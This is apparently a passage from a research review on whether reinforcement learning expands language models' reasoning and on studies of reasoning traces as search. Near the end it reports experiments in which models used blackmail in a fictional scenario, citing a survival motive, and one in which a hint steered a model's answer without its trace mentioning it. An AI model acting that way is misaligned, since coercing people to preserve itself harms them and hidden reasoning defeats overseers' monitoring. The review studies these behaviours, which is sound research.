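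In one run, longer training widened the difference. Between steps 150 and 450, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's, so the test can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve.

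The team also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They were about as predictable as the solutions the base model tends to write itself, which suggests that the base model could have produced them. But the team checked only two problems.

### Longer training and a statistical re-test

By contrast, according to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Mingjie Liu and colleagues claimed in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Yue's team had left open whether much more training could do this.

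Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested both claims. On 1,060 competition problems, the ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters started 11.4 points ahead of its base model, fell behind at around 25 attempts, and was 2.1 points behind at 128. This is evidence against a lasting advantage in mathematics, but it leaves the question open for the several other subjects ProRL's training covered.

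The re-test also gave little support to the claims of Yue's team. Four of the models they had used as evidence fell behind their base models on Yang's graphs, but for three of them the loss could have been chance. The fourth model's loss was narrowly significant, but not after a correction for the number of models tested. The estimates for every $k$ reuse the same attempts at each problem, so a few unlucky problems can keep a curve below zero for a long stretch. Adding problems reduces this uncertainty much more than adding attempts.

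The limit on response length can also make a base model look worse than it is. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the version trained from it, and never overtook that version. It did overtake it when the limit was 32,000 tokens. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss even at the higher limit.

The losses that held up came from a small number of problems. Of the 1,060 problems, the ProRL model never solved 33 that its base model had solved, and it solved 11 that the base model never had. Training can affect equally difficult problems very differently. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model succeeded in 105 attempts at one problem and in none at the other.

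On the lost problems, the trained model usually finished normally and repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Yang tried to get the model to solve nine such problems, found in an earlier run, by starting it off with part of a correct solution. Even with 4,096 tokens of that solution, the model reached the right answer only 17.2% of the time. So the training had made the model tend toward the wrong answer throughout the solution, as well as making a good opening rare.

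Yang then trained several models from one 1.5-billion-parameter base and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of the hard problems in a set of 3,000. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems, although this reversal was statistically reliable for only one of them. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions solved 24 more problems than the base model. This agrees with the distillation result, since worked solutions can contain steps that the model would hardly ever have tried.

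### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Counting solved problems doesn't show what the trained model does differently. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by changing how a base model generates text, without retraining it. They used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to test Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. Training raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

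If training only makes the base model favour its own most probable answers, a sampler should be able to do the same without training. Karan and Du had proposed *power sampling* for this purpose. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results to sum to 1, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The sampler approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and tending to keep the more probable versions.

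On AIME, power sampling recovered essentially none of the gain. Accuracy on the 2022–2024 problems was 10.0% with and without it. On the 2025 problems, accuracy was 13.8% with power sampling and 13.3% when always picking the most probable next token. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, power sampling recovered 18% of the gain. The limit of 8,192 tokens may have lowered its AIME scores, because the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

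The most successful method compared the two models' most probable next tokens at each position. It used the trained model's token where they differed and sampled from the base model as usual everywhere else. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and the method recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

Every response produced this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. The team therefore separated the effect of the first word from that of the later choices:

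| How the base model generates | First-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normally | 10.0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Starting with "Alright", then using its own top token where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Using the trained model's top token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone, for comparison | 19.3% |

Forcing the single word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The base model often starts calculating at once, so "Alright" probably works by making it write a more deliberate kind of solution that it had already learned. The later choices contributed more, and most of their benefit depended on using the trained model's token rather than committing to the base model's most likely one.

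Those choices involve more than a few verbal habits. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In successful borrowed-token solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording.

### Choosing among steps the base model can carry out

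Zhang's results fit the learned-policy reading well. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so it could carry out most of a solution once something else had made certain choices. Its confidence also carried information about where those choices were. Given one position where the two models' predictions differed most and one other position, a classifier using only the base model's confidence could tell which was which about 97% of the time. But the base model lacked a good way to decide which token to write at those positions.

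Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned when to use each of its two methods, which is a simpler case of the same thing. A model solving an AIME problem has to choose a method repeatedly, and the methods aren't labeled.

But 4% understates the trained model's contribution. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 from the trained model, and every one of those affected what the base model wrote next. The trained model also ran a full forward pass before supplying each token, so it could pass on the result of a calculation as well as choose the next step. In one problem about a game where players could remove one or four pieces, the base model was about to write that a player removes two, and the trained model's token changed this to four. Numbers made up only 2.2% of the replacements in the successful solutions to problems the base model had missed, or about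 five per solution. The experiment therefore can't separate the trained model's help in choosing steps from its help in carrying them out.

The mixed method also did better than the trained model when both had many attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

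The method's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Generating 92% of the attempts entirely with the trained model and the rest entirely with the base model gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the models within each solution. The method isn't an efficient substitute for training, because it runs both models for every token.

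This weakens an inference from Yue's test. The trained model solved no more problems than its base model in 256 attempts, yet its choices helped the base model solve more. The trained model's narrower range of attempts had hidden part of what it had learned. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

### Changes inside the model

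Some of the measured gain from reinforcement learning has little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained one autoencoder on vectors from the base model and all its later versions so they could follow the same feature throughout training.

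In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a short training run mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the boundaries between steps. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% under the training reward, which required a particular answer format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when the format was ignored. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's internal vectors improved accuracy about as much as the training did, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to present answers so that the checker could find them.

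Another 2,000 steps of training did raise mathematical accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du's team also found features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing them on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training, so this improvement was harder to reproduce than the formatting.

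To test whether the trained model was solving problems that the base model could not, the researchers collected 29 grade-school problems that another 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model had answered by always choosing the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 64 attempts from this base model instead, it solved all 29 problems.

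These problems were not very difficult for the base model, which solved them in 23.5% of attempts on average, so the result provides little evidence about problems that a base model solves once in thousands of attempts. Even for similar problems, 29 successes out of 29 are compatible with the base model being unable to solve up to about 10% of them. And because the problems came from a different model, they don't show whether the model that was trained longer improved beyond what its own base model could already do.

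Prompting a base model with worked examples is another way to estimate what it already knows. In the same study, this raised a base model's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500 benchmark, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Existing skills that a prompt can bring out therefore explain nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on the grade-school problems, but only about a third of the gain on MATH-500.

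### Problems the base model never solved

Reinforcement learning should stay close to what a model can already do. As with the string functions, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because the usual algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues on similar grounds that, without outside help, training can only strengthen, preserve or lose solutions that the base model already samples.

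However, a model can improve on a problem without being rewarded for it, because practice on other problems changes the same weights. In Yuan and colleagues' work with string functions, practice on pairs of functions helped with longer chains, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. Some problems that a base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, although losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

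Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to give the model a first success on problems just beyond its ability. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find how hard it was for the current model. They picked ten problems that it solved only after about 32 attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve within 256. They trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this process three times.

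The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but, judging by the totals, failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't separate their effect from the effect of reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a strong reasoning model's traces, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH-500. The set-up may have cut off its answers or failed to recognise them. If so, part of the apparent expansion could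 come from learning to finish answers in the expected form, as in Du's short run.

### Agents that can look things up

An agent that can use tools can gather more information within one attempt, as well as make more attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced the measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may use a tool up to $T$ times. For example, if an agent is asked the nationality of a film's director and doesn't know who directed the film, it must look up the film before it can search for the director. Many attempts with only one search each won't help unless it guesses right.

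They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searches, then tested it on 100 new questions of this dependent kind. With one attempt per question, the base model did slightly better, scoring 36.3% against the trained model's 33.5%. With 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, the trained model solved 81 questions and the base model 77. This reverses the pattern in Yue's experiments, where more attempts favored the base model. The team interprets the result as a real expansion of what the agent can do.

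The numbers are too small to support that conclusion alone. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. In a control test on mathematics without tools, it gained three problems and lost three, so some turnover happens anyway. Questions that needed two independent searches also produced five gains and one loss. Combining the two sets of questions gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time under the same assumption.

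Varying the number of searches helps to explain the gain. Both models stopped improving after about two searches, so the trained model hadn't learned to use longer series of searches, but it made better use of what it found. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to reweighting strategies that the base model already had, and most of the unfamiliar text in successful attempts was in the reasoning about search results. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that the base model couldn't answer the new questions in any number of attempts, which they had tested only up to 64.

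A copy trained by imitation on the same 200 questions solved 73, fewer than the base model, and tried far fewer different sequences of searches. Imitation had helped in Yang's experiment, so its effect seems to depend on whether the examples add useful solutions or just replace varied strategies with a narrow set.

### Lucky answers and rare skills

A correct answer among hundreds of attempts isn't always evidence of a correct solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A model's guesses are not random, so its chances could be higher or lower.

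Yue and colleagues checked some of the solutions by hand for this reason. They looked at the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models also caught up in programming, which is a stronger test because code that passes many checks is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

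Reading solutions isn't foolproof, however. One solution that the team prints as correct is for a problem that asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model eventually uses the right formula, but it adds the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and calculates the amount to subtract as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its answer, 73, is correct.

Failures are just as hard to interpret because, as with the string functions, pass@k can't distinguish a skill the model very rarely shows from one it lacks. Yang calculates that a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have only a 4% chance of solving it at least once in 4,096 attempts.

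A language model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write any solution by chance. Many samplers discard the least likely tokens, which can make a solution impossible to sample, but this is a sampler setting rather than a limit of the model. Calling a skill "absent" therefore requires specifying a number of attempts, such as 256 or 4,096.

The distinction between reliability and new ability is less useful for long problems. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct choices among steps the base model can already carry out. If the base model makes each choice correctly half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises this to 95% per choice, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Someone who gave each model 1,000 attempts would almost certainly conclude that the trained one had gained an ability, even though it had only become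 better at choosing among familiar steps.

### From small open models to the largest systems

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Yue's team tested models with up to 32 billion, but Yang's re-test of the 32-billion model was inconclusive. Zhang's team tested forced openings on only one model, and Du's experiments on removing features gave no clear result above 1.5 billion parameters. The exact figures, such as the 4% of tokens or the 25 attempts before a base model overtakes the reasoning model, may not hold for a system like GPT-6 Astra.

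Larger models could change the conclusion, not just the figures. A stronger base model occasionally solves harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward and build on. Yang's larger models showed no clear loss at 32,000 tokens, which is consistent with this, though they were also trained differently. The largest systems may also be trained for far longer, on many more kinds of task and with tools, whereas Zhang's main model was trained for 460 steps on mathematics alone.

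The argument about groups of failed attempts should also apply to larger systems that use the same kind of training, because it depends on how the algorithm calculates its updates. But developers can get around this limit by supplying easier problems, partial credit or solutions from another model. Outsiders often can't tell how much each one contributed, and they can't run the pass@k test without access to the base model.

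Even with access, the test takes a lot of compute. Zhang's team used about 1,000 GPU-hours to generate 256 mixed responses to each of 120 problems with a pair of small models.

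## Studies of reasoning traces as search

The comparisons in the previous section mostly measured accuracy. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, one by trying alternatives and the other by going straight to it, so researchers have also studied the traces themselves. They label the parts of a trace, or change one part and see whether the answer changes.

### What a search contains

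A trace counts as a search only if it has candidate states, moves between them, a way to judge them, and returns to earlier states. In Countdown, a state is the set of numbers the player still has, and a move combines two of them. Long addition has only one correct move at each point, so a model that adds up a column twice is checking a step rather than searching.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls an exploration systematic if every move is legal, it reaches at least one goal, and every state in it helps to reach a goal or rule out a dead end. A dead end is a non-goal state from which the solver can't directly reach anything new. This definition only suits problems that have solutions, because even an exhaustive search of an unsolvable puzzle never reaches a goal.

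They also calculate what happens to a solver that sometimes skips branches. Suppose that $m$ solutions lie at depth $d$ in a tree that forks in two at every level, and that at each fork the solver keeps the branch it needs with probability $q$. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

$$1-(1-q^{d-1})^m.$$

If $q$ is 0.95 and there are ten solutions, the solver almost always succeeds at depth 10, but only 57% of the time at depth 50 and 6% at depth 100. On shallow problems it would look as reliable as a solver that never skips a branch. The formula is optimistic because it treats the solutions as independent, while one skipped branch near the top of the tree can remove several of them at once.

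### Search run from outside the trace

A program can run the search and use the model only to supply steps or whole attempts. The simplest version samples many answers and keeps the best. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) describes how sampling several possible next steps at each point turns a single chain into a tree, whose branches give a pool of answers. The method in *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) cuts a finished trace at intermediate points, has the model continue from each one, and takes the most common answer. This improved accuracy on the 2024 AIME by up to 13%.

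In these methods the program decides where to branch and which result to keep, so success doesn't show that the model can search unaided. When the model searches within a single trace, it has to make those decisions itself, but it can also read its failed attempts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, note that external methods typically lack this information and waste effort on repeated attempts. Some systems combine the two approaches, for example by pairing a model that reasons at length with a proof checker.

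### Traces labelled sentence by sentence

In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld studied recordings of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, and divided their work into episodes such as analysing, planning, exploring and verifying. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied these categories to 15 models' solutions to 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences, and agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set of about 7,000 sentences.

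The clearest comparison is between the two modes of one model, Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought:

| Share of tokens | With long reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing | 26% | 13% |
| Implementing (calculating, carrying out a method) | 37% | 66% |
| Exploring | 12% | 1% |
| Verifying | 11% | 3% |
| Average length in tokens | 12,931 | 2,649 |

Without long reasoning, the model mostly moved forward from one calculation to the next. Reasoning traces often looped between exploring and either verifying or monitoring (commenting on progress, such as writing that an approach is getting messy). These loops were among the patterns that best distinguished reasoning traces from other responses.

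However, a model can check its work repeatedly while searching very little. On a set of grade-school problems, the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B spent 56% of its tokens verifying and under 4% exploring. The labels also depend heavily on wording, since sentences labelled as exploration tend to contain words such as "maybe" and "suspect". They don't show whether an attempt reaches a new state. A model can also learn the pattern by imitation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces divided its tokens among the episodes much as DeepSeek-R1 did, despite being hundreds of times smaller.

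Li and colleagues fitted a regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models to see how the patterns relate to correctness. In correct traces, exploration more often led to monitoring or fresh analysis. Wrong traces contained more exploration overall and more often went straight from exploring to an answer. This doesn't show that exploring causes mistakes, because hard problems are likely to produce both more exploration and more mistakes.

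### When backtracking goes with wrong answers

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, looked more closely at when models backtrack. They used 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with reasoning switched off, scored each line for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. The researchers grouped backtracks into a burst when each started within 500 words of the one before.

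Traces that backtracked early often still reached the correct answer. On the 2024 problems, the first moderate backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. The rate of backtracking differed most near the end. In the last twentieth, 4–5% of lines in correct traces were backtracks, compared with 21–25% in wrong traces.

Wrong traces also contained more bursts of two or more backtracks than correct ones, averaging 4.8 against 1.9, but they were far longer, with a median of 14,898 words against 5,752. Both groups had roughly one burst per 3,000 words. With a stricter threshold for backtracks, wrong traces had one burst per 3,700 words and correct traces had one per 4,800. Length therefore explains much of the difference in the number of bursts, but not their concentration near the end.

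Length was also at least as good for picking out bad traces. Discarding every trace over 10,000 words raised the accuracy of the remaining 2024 traces from 73.2% to 82.9%. A filter based on bursts raised it to 77.8% and discarded more traces. Bursts were more useful for deciding early whether to stop a trace, because a length limit that early would discard nearly every trace. Wrong traces were also longer and had more bursts with two other models and on two other benchmarks, but there were no human labels to check the scoring.

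In one of the traces, the model repaired a step but still failed at the search. The problem reduces to finding the smallest positive $m$ for which $m^4+1$ is divisible by $17^2$. The model started from numbers of the form $2 + 17t$, made an algebra mistake, and concluded that there was no solution. After finding that this contradicted a theorem, it looked for the mistake. Its final answer was 134, which satisfies the condition but is not the smallest solution, since 110 also works. There are four solutions below $17^2$, one for each of four remainders after division by 17, and a systematic search would have compared them all.

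d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used a stricter criterion, looking for traces in which the model changed its whole strategy. They found such shifts in about 6% of more than a million traces, mostly from small models at various stages of reinforcement learning. In the mathematics traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 14% with a shift and 33% without. Part of this gap reflects the difficulty of the problems. At one sampling setting, the raw gap was about 12 points, but it fell to about 6 when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

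Even that comparison can't show that changing strategy did harm, because a model has more reason to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. When the researchers had the model try again after adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The main comparison didn't include a second attempt without that sentence, so the gain may have come from the extra attempt alone.

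### Why "Wait" is weak evidence

Language models can get better at math through reinforcement learning without learning to write "wait", a word many people have taken as a sign that this training teaches models to reconsider. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models. Among 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from bases that hardly used it, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 still almost never wrote "wait". One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% while using the word four times in 2.4 million tokens.

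The word "Wait" usually comes from training text. In OLMo-3, an open model, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a late stage of pre-training that included reasoning traces. One reinforcement learning recipe then raised it to about 12.7. Another recipe eliminated the word from a small model that Kou's team had fine-tuned on traces full of it, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

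The word "wait" gives some information about whether a recent step was wrong. The team gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and let it continue. After reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" within two sentences of 73.7% of the errors, but also after 25.4% of the correct steps. If one step in 20 were wrong, only about 13% of the uses of "wait" would follow an error.

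A model can also write "wait" after it has effectively settled on an answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before the answer's probability jumps, which extend or reconsider the reasoning, from later uses, which tend to recheck or restate it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that preventing models from writing "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words made reasoning more efficient with acceptable performance.

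Using another model to identify real revisions can also be unreliable. In a sample of OLMo-3's sentences, human experts found that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One judge model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's came close to the human figures. The sample had only 60 sentences, but most studies that label traces rely on model judges.

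### Changing a trace to see which steps matter

A better test of a step is to run the model many times with and without it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut traces before and after each step, had the model finish from each point 50 times, and measured how often it reached the original answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This step had no effect on the chance of reaching the answer. Later the model wrote a step that began with the same words but suggested the error might be in the coordinates of point A, where it found a wrong sign. This step raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

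Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare, especially in long reasoning traces. For Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning helped mostly by raising the share of traces that were already likely to succeed at the first step, from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but a reliable search would produce the same result. A solver that tries every branch is certain to succeed from the start, so no single step changes its chance of success, but it still has to search to find the answer.

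In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of measuring a sentence's importance in 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. When they stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations changed the answer most. When they instead let the model write a different sentence and continue normally, planning and backtracking sentences mattered more than calculations. This makes sense if a plan largely determines which calculations follow, because the model would then usually redo a calculation that was removed. The result also fits the earlier finding that a base model could write most of a successful solution if a trained model supplied a few of the tokens.

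One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. Rechecking the multiplication would give 20 again, so the model has to check whether the method is right.

The same team also blocked later text from attending to one sentence at a time. The effects correlated only modestly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average. One reason is that blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on later text, while resampling also captures effects that pass through other sentences.

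Deleting a step can give misleading results if the model writes the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace. Inserting text can also mislead. In scenarios where models might threaten to expose private information, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns barely changed the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at the same point in the trace had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the threats. Earlier experiments that inserted errors into traces may therefore have underestimated how much models rely on what they write.

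Some steps seem to have no effect. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives an example in which altering a verification step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than a hundred-billionth. This is good evidence that the model didn't use that check, but it doesn't show whether the model used other checks in the same trace.

### Search habits before reinforcement learning

Language models can verify their results and backtrack before reinforcement learning begins. Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles. Afterward, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama did.

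To test whether these habits caused the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included backtracking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces that showed these habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Filler text of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so room for more tokens wasn't enough. Training Llama on ordinary mathematical text rich in these habits also let it match Qwen.

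This is stronger evidence than a count of backtracks, because the researchers added the habits and then measured what changed. It also fits the modular arithmetic finding that reinforcement learning selects among methods a model already has. When the Claude traces included several habits, reinforcement learning made the model backtrack and check more, but set subgoals and work backward from the target less. The conclusion applies to a small model learning Countdown, and a different task could favour other habits.

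Qwen continued to search throughout training, but its wording changed. At first it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations until one worked, without commenting on the failures. Counting verification phrases would have suggested that the model was checking less, although it still had to recognise which attempts had failed.

### Losing track of a search

A model can have these habits and still search unsystematically. Lu and colleagues tested reasoning models from early 2025 on eight tasks, requiring a fixed format for the steps so that a program could check them. One task was the 24 game, which is like Countdown with a target of 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Alibaba's QwQ-32B alternated between two failing ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

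In other cases, models reused numbers, stopped before covering all possibilities, or returned to the wrong earlier state. A conventional search program avoids these mistakes by keeping a list of the states it has visited and a stack of unfinished branches. A language model has to recover this information from a long text. Lu and colleagues suggest that models often notice repetition only when it is recent. The required format may have made the task harder, since the models had to follow unfamiliar writing rules as well as solve the problem.

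### Building a search from learned steps

The Stream of Search model, trained on full search logs, had to fit each search into one growing text. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) trained models to split a search into subproblems and solve each in a separate call. When the model makes a call, a program pauses the current text and starts a new one. When the model returns an answer, the program adds it to the paused text and discards the work that produced it.

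They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve satisfiability problems this way. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in a formula true. For example, given the clauses "not $a$, or $b$", "not $a$, or not $b$", and "$a$ or $c$", the model might first try $a$ = true, which requires $b$ to be both true and false. Calls that try each value of $b$ return "No", so the call for $a$ = true also returns "No". The model then tries $a$ = false, which leaves only $c$, and a call with $c$ = true returns "Yes".

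Within each call, the model only has to read the simplified clauses, recognise whether the branch is finished, and either choose a variable or return an answer. It can apply these small skills in the same way at any depth. The result of each call determines what the next one does, so the model can search by combining learned steps, including the step of giving up on a branch.

The model solved 98% of easy problems, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which were not in its training data. Guessing would give 50%. If the model either searched correctly or guessed, a score of 64% would mean it searched correctly on only 28% of the hard problems. Much larger models scored between 46% and 53% on these problems, but they weren't trained on the search traces, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion.

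A second experiment, on 4×4 Go, is a fairer comparison. The researchers trained three versions of a small transformer on the same solver's searches, which determine whether the player to move can force a win. One version wrote the search as an ordinary chain of thought. Another used a method called PENCIL, which keeps a single text but can erase finished work. The third used recursive calls.

| Result on new positions | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive calls |
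|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the solver's search | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| The same, on longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Gave the right final answer | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Gave the right answer with a valid search | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

On about 15% of positions, the chain-of-thought version gave the right answer without a valid search to support it. The board was small and there were only two possible answers, so it could often succeed by a shortcut. Grading only the answers would have made the three versions look almost equally good.

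Yang and colleagues also prove that recursion greatly reduces how much text the model needs to have in view. For inputs of length $n$ and an active text of length $S(n) \geq n$, recursive calls can solve any problem in

$$\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S(n))}).$$

If the active text can grow only polynomially, an ordinary chain of thought can solve only problems in P, while a model that makes recursive calls can solve any problem that takes exponential time. An ordinary chain would need an exponentially longer text to solve all of these problems. Theorists have proved that the second class is larger, so this advantage doesn't depend on a conjecture. But the recursive model may have to generate exponentially many tokens in total, so these searches can still take too much computation to be practical.

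In both experiments, the training data showed the model when to branch and when to turn back. The results show that a model can learn to carry out a search procedure, but not how often ordinary reasoning models discover such procedures on their own.

### Searching for a solution and choosing an action

Searching for the steps of a solution is different from choosing an action for its expected effects in the world. In Countdown, the prompt supplies the goal, arithmetic determines the result of each move, and a bad move wastes only a few tokens. Choosing an action for its effects requires predicting what different actions would cause, preferring some outcomes to others, and acting on that preference.

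The Go model comes close to choosing by consequences within its game, since it works out where moves lead and whether they win. But the rules define winning, and the model's task is to label positions rather than to bring about a result it prefers. Its ability to follow a game tree doesn't show that it would predict and compare outcomes in any other setting. Choosing by consequences also doesn't require a visible search, because a model might compare two simple outcomes in one forward pass and write only its decision.

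A mention of consequences in a trace doesn't show that they affected the choice. Macar and colleagues studied traces in which four models used blackmail in a fictional scenario. Some contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Keeping such statements out of the rest of the trace had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

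The models therefore didn't need to write down that motive, but a preference could still have influenced them without appearing in the text. In another experiment by the same team, a hint in the prompt gradually pushed a model towards a wrong answer even though its trace never mentioned the hint. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. To test whether survival affects a model's decision, researchers would need to vary only whether it faces shutdown and compare what it does.

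## What AI-found mathematical proofs show about recombination and search

Unlike Countdown and 4×4 Go, research mathematics has no short list of legal moves, and no program can work out the answers in advance. In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and no model could have copied those solutions from its training text.

Some early AI-found proofs were weaker evidence than they looked. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of these problems, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another, number 728, was open but minor and was solved with known methods. The unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model settled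 in May, is a much better test because mathematicians had tried to solve it for 80 years.

### The unit distance problem

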